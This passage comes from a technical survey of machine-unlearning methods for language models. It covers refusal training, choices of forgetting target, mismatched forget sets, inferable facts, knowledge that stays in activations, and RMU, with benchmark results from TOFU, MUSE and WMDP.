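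Training the model to refuse at the start of its reply also leaves later positions untouched. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) therefore trains the model to refuse partway through the stored answer as well. Half of the training examples begin with the refusal. The other half begin with the first $i$ tokens of the stored answer and then refuse, where $i$ is chosen with probability proportional to $1/i$. For a fifteen-token answer, the refusal would come after one token in about 15 per cent of all examples. This training covers a user who supplies the start of the stored answer, but does not directly cover one who supplies a paraphrase.

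*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) comes closer to covering paraphrases, with a method for models that also take images. As in BS-S, the model samples its own replies, but training gives it a target instead of only lowering the probability of those replies. The target comes from a frozen copy of the model, prompted to act as if it did not know the answer. Even with that prompt, the copy tends to complete the answer once part of it has been written, so the method blocks the tokens of every known name for the answer before using the copy's predictions.

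Models trained to refuse can also claim ignorance about things they should still know. Yuan and colleagues found that the usual retain terms did not prevent this.

### Comparing the destinations

| Destination | Typical reply to a forgotten question | Resemblance to TOFU's retrained model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over the vocabulary (PDU) | Often incoherent | Low, since the retrained model is fluent and confident | Fluency |
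| Flat at the sensitive words (PALU) | The stored sentence with another fact | Fairly high | Invented facts, sometimes odd words |
| Vague answer (ReLearn) | Fluent, with no details | Low | Evasive replies that an outsider may recognise |
| Invented answer (AltPO) | Fluent and false | Highest | Misinformation |
| Refusal | "I don't know" | Low | May hide the fact, or spread to other questions |

Uniform predictions imitate ignorance poorly, because a model that never trained on a fact still makes good guesses about it, as the 0.40 for informative tokens shows. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) instead takes the reference distribution from held-out data that the model never trained on. This target is probably closer to ignorance, but someone has to find suitable data for each request.

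Options that do better in the resemblance column tend to do worse in the cost column. Judged against the retrained model, AltPO's invented parents are a success. But Gu and colleagues consider invented substitutes dishonest and more misleading than openly admitting uncertainty. Mekala and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that developers adapt the model's behaviour after the forgetting step.

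Where the probability goes should probably depend on the reason for unlearning. An invented plot for a novel harms nobody, but an invented diagnosis could harm the person who asked for the real one to be removed, and an invented home address may be somebody else's. When an invented answer could cause harm, a refusal is better, provided that the model learns to refuse after the fact has lost its probability. Gu and colleagues first apply RMU and then train the model to say that it doesn't know. After two rounds of questions, their model still refused nearly twice as often as one trained with the next best method.

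## What else leaves forgotten knowledge in a model?

A fact can survive unlearning even if none of its paraphrases gains probability. Suppression may not carry over to a reworded question, and NPO's push against the answer may weaken too early. The forget set may leave the fact out, the model may keep other facts that imply it, or the model's internal activations may still carry it. Forgotten facts can also turn up in replies from models unlearned with methods that never push down an answer's probability.

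### Forget sets that don't match the model

People who ask a developer to delete their data can't see what the model learned, so their list of what to remove may not match it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, call this forget-set misalignment. The list may omit facts that the model learned (under-unlearning) or include facts that it never learned (out-of-knowledge unlearning).

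Kim and colleagues reproduced both forms on TOFU with Llama 2 7B Chat. For each of 20 authors, they took 15 question-answer pairs and split them into three groups of five. They trained the model on two of the groups and on everything about the other 180 authors, but not on the third group. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent (GA) on one of two forget sets. The table gives the average probability of the stored answers, adjusted for length.

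| Facts | Before | Forget set: one learned group | Forget set: the same group plus the unlearned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and listed | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but not listed | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other TOFU authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

With the shorter list, the omitted facts fell about as far as facts about unrelated authors, so nearly all of their decline was general damage. Kim and colleagues checked this with an approximation for how much one ascent step on a forget set $F$ raises the loss on other data $D$:

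$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle,$$

where $g_F$ and $g_D$ are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. This inner product combines the similarity term $\mathcal{K}$ with the residuals at both texts. It was almost the same for the omitted facts as for other authors throughout training, so having the same author gave two facts almost no extra similarity. TOFU teaches each fact in a separate pair, however. Facts learned in one paragraph might behave differently, as they did for Wu and colleagues.

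The squeezing effect doesn't predict what happens to facts left off the forget list, because they answer different questions. To tell whether omission or squeezing explains why a fact survived, a developer can check whether it was on the list. If it wasn't, adding it should lower its probability. If it was, and only the wording on the list became unlikely, squeezing may be the cause.

Adding the facts that the model had never learned had little effect on the listed facts and did a lot of damage elsewhere. This is probably because a GA step pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so early in training most of the push comes from answers that the model hadn't learned.

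A request to remove an answer the model never learned could also make squeezing worse. Such an answer starts out unlikely, which is the valley case in Ren and Sutherland's analysis, where the most likely other token gains probability and the rest lose it. If a developer tried to unlearn a person's diagnosis that the model had never learned, the model might become more confident in whatever it would have guessed about that person's health. Kim and colleagues did not test this.

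Their remedy, CONFS, builds the list from the model itself. It prompts the model for facts about a person, uses GPT-4o to split the replies into single facts, asks follow-up questions, and drops facts that the model doesn't repeat consistently. BS-S also takes its targets from the model's output, but it collects more answers to questions already on the list, whereas CONFS looks for facts missing from the list.

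On TOFU's 10 per cent task, GA cut the probability of the stored answers from 0.99 to 0.37 with the CONFS list and to 0.30 with TOFU's own forget set. The retained answers kept a probability of 0.62 with the CONFS list and 0.33 with the forget set. But 54 per cent of the facts on the CONFS list were not in the forget set. Two simpler ways of questioning the model produced lists with higher shares of such facts, 68 and 91 per cent. Some of these extra facts may be stable inventions, which Kim and colleagues keep on purpose because the model would still give them to a user.

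### Facts that follow from other facts

Unlearning may remove from a model the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but leave the fact that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) count this as incomplete unlearning in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. From YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia, they chose 200 facts that were already present in each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They then used five methods, including GA and NPO, to unlearn these facts.

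To test a fact, they asked the unlearned model about related facts, offering "yes", "no" and "unknown" as answers. They kept the facts that the model confirmed with reasonable confidence and that linked the target fact's subject to its object in at most three steps. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly those facts supported the target. The score is the fraction by which this rating falls after unlearning, so 1 means that no support remains and 0 means no change.

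One fact targeted for unlearning was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model was unsure about this, but it still confirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target fact from these two answers. The inference is plausible but not certain, since a company can own a building that another firm designed.

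Wei and colleagues compared their score with one that considers only the target fact. Including related facts lowered the score by at least 20 per cent in most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format, and by more than 30 per cent in over half. Many of the large percentages come from runs that unlearned almost nothing, where, for example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74 per cent. Of the 12 runs that scored above 0.5 on the target alone, the score fell by at least 20 per cent in five and by more than 30 per cent in only one.

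The judge makes the inference, not the unlearned model, so the score measures what an outsider could conclude from the model's remaining knowledge. This may be more than the model would state when asked. The test also can't detect the squeezing effect, because its three fixed options don't allow paraphrased answers.

Comparison with a retrained model can separate the two explanations. If the forget set contains only the sentence about the siblings, a model retrained without it would still learn who their father is and would support the same inference. By that standard, unlearning has failed if a paraphrase is more likely than in the retrained model, but not if the same inference is still possible.

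For facts learned in pre-training, there is usually no retrained model to compare against, but a developer can unlearn the supporting facts and see what changes. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, did this with 100 relationships from Harry Potter for each of two models. They compared three forget sets. The first had only the target facts, and the second added every supporting fact that their search had found. The third added only enough supporting facts to break every chain of inference found, chosen so that the model's total confidence in them was as low as possible. The table shows results for NPO with a retain term.

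| Forget set | Qwen3.5 27B: chains weakened | Nearby facts unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Unlearning all the supporting facts broke nearly every chain but severely damaged Gemma's knowledge of nearby facts. Unlearning only the minimum cut avoided most of that damage but left many chains usable in Gemma.

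This score measures only the supporting facts, so unlearning them was almost bound to raise it. It would be more useful here to measure how often the model still states the target fact. If the model had been deducing that fact, removing Arthur's link to Ron, along with any other facts that imply the target, should make the model state it less often. Removing the link should change little if a paraphrase had gained the probability instead. Since unlearning also damages nearby facts, the experiment would need a control that removes the same number of unrelated facts about the same characters.

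### Knowledge that stays in the activations

A model can also carry information that its output layer doesn't use. Softmax allows this because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 3, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 13, 12 and 11. If the output layer turns some change in the hidden vector into an equal shift of all logits, that change doesn't affect what the model writes.

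Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a paper with the same main title as the one on inference, formalise this with two bounds:

$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. $S$ is the sensitive fact, $R$ the hidden vector, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the next token. $\mu_S$ is the average position of $R$ along a chosen direction, and it depends on the fact. $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely these average positions spread, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around them. $\varepsilon$ measures how unequally the output layer shifts the logits when $R$ moves along that direction. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the next token reveals nothing about the fact that the text so far doesn't, but the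 hidden vector can still reveal a great deal.

The theorem is better read as an illustration than as a description of a trained model, because it assumes that the noise is independent of the text so far. In the setup that Reisizadeh and colleagues describe, the text completely determines the hidden vector, so the vector cannot contain such noise.

Their measurements are the stronger evidence. They trained a separate decoder for each layer and compared the forgotten content it could recover with what the model wrote. On TOFU, MUSE's news articles and WMDP's biology questions, most unlearned models had more recoverable content in some internal layers than in their outputs. In one MUSE example, the NPO model answered 2004, but the decoder for a late layer still produced the correct year, 2005.

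The decoders were trained on part of the forget set, so some of their success could come from learning what typical answers look like. Running the same measurement on a retrained model would show how much. The squeezing effect would also help the decoders succeed, since a model that writes "English" after "She mainly writes in" must carry that information in its activations.

Distinguishing hidden storage from squeezing requires measuring the model's outputs as well as its activations. The knowledge is hidden if the total probability of all answers stating the fact has fallen to the retrained model's level, but the activations still reveal more about the fact than the retrained model's do. If that total is still high, the fact isn't hidden.

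The results on TOFU suggest that much of the knowledge was not hidden. Reisizadeh and colleagues, who had earlier introduced leak@k, measured how often at least one of 64 sampled replies revealed the stored answer. The rate was 84 per cent for the original model, 76 per cent for NPO and 97 per cent for RMU. In their earlier study, a retrained model of the same size reached only 62 per cent, even with 128 replies.

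They also propose PARS, which adds a penalty to NPO for content that the decoders can recover. PARS changed the sampled replies little, with 74 per cent revealing the answer at least once. Its benefit was clearer on the news articles. After brief further training on part of the forgotten text, the score for reciting the articles rose from 0.3 to 41.5 for NPO and from 0.9 to 26.8 for PARS. On TOFU, the two methods were equally vulnerable to such training.

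### A method that doesn't push answers down

GA, NPO, BS-T and BS-S all lower the probabilities of answers. RMU changes activations instead. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|h(x)-c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|h(x)-h_0(x)\right\|^2,$$

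where $h(x)$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ is the same vector in the original model. The random direction $u$ stays fixed, $c$ sets the length of the target vector and $\alpha$ is the retain weight. No answer probability appears in the loss, so the derivation of how a GA step raises the likely alternatives doesn't apply, though softmax still does.

Dang and colleagues show that if the forget-set vectors all end up near $c\,u$ with a little random noise, the logits become random too, and they argue that this produces wrong or nonsensical replies. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, point out that if the vectors all reach the same point, the later layers can't distinguish the forgotten questions, so the model must answer them alike.

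Li and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 1B, after RMU, answered the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language with "Hsiao Yun-Hwa-to conformity of routine mathematical literature lies in English." The garbled reply still contains her name and the right language, so the vectors had not merged into one point. One possible reason is that the forget term fails to converge when the activations are longer than $c$, as Dang and colleagues found.

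The example shows that "English" can appear after unlearning with a method that never pushes the stored answer down, so finding the word in a reply is not enough to diagnose the squeezing effect. The word's appearance also doesn't show that the model remembered the fact, because English is an easy guess.

Shkabrii and colleagues' baseline for guessing is how often a model would predict the right token if its predictions were unrelated to the preceding text. On TOFU this is about 1 per cent, which is too low for a question with an obvious answer.

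The RMU model's replies to other questions are mixed. Asked for the book by Xin Lee Williams, it answered "The Village That Vanishes From Us", close to the stored title, "The Village That Vanished". This is better evidence of surviving knowledge than "English", although the model could have taken the pattern from the question, which mentions a book called "The Town That Drowned". Asked about the setting of Rajeev Majumdar's novels, the model lost the fact and kept repeating the word "settings".

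A single reply also can't show whether any probability moved, since it is only the most likely wording after training. A fairer comparison would run NPO and RMU until the stored answers were equally unlikely, then sample many replies from both models and from a retrained one. If the fact appeared about as often after RMU as after NPO, lowering the answers' probability would probably not be the main reason the fact survives. If it appeared much more often after NPO, the squeezing effect would be a better explanation, provided the RMU model still wrote fluent sentences, since gibberish would also lower its count.
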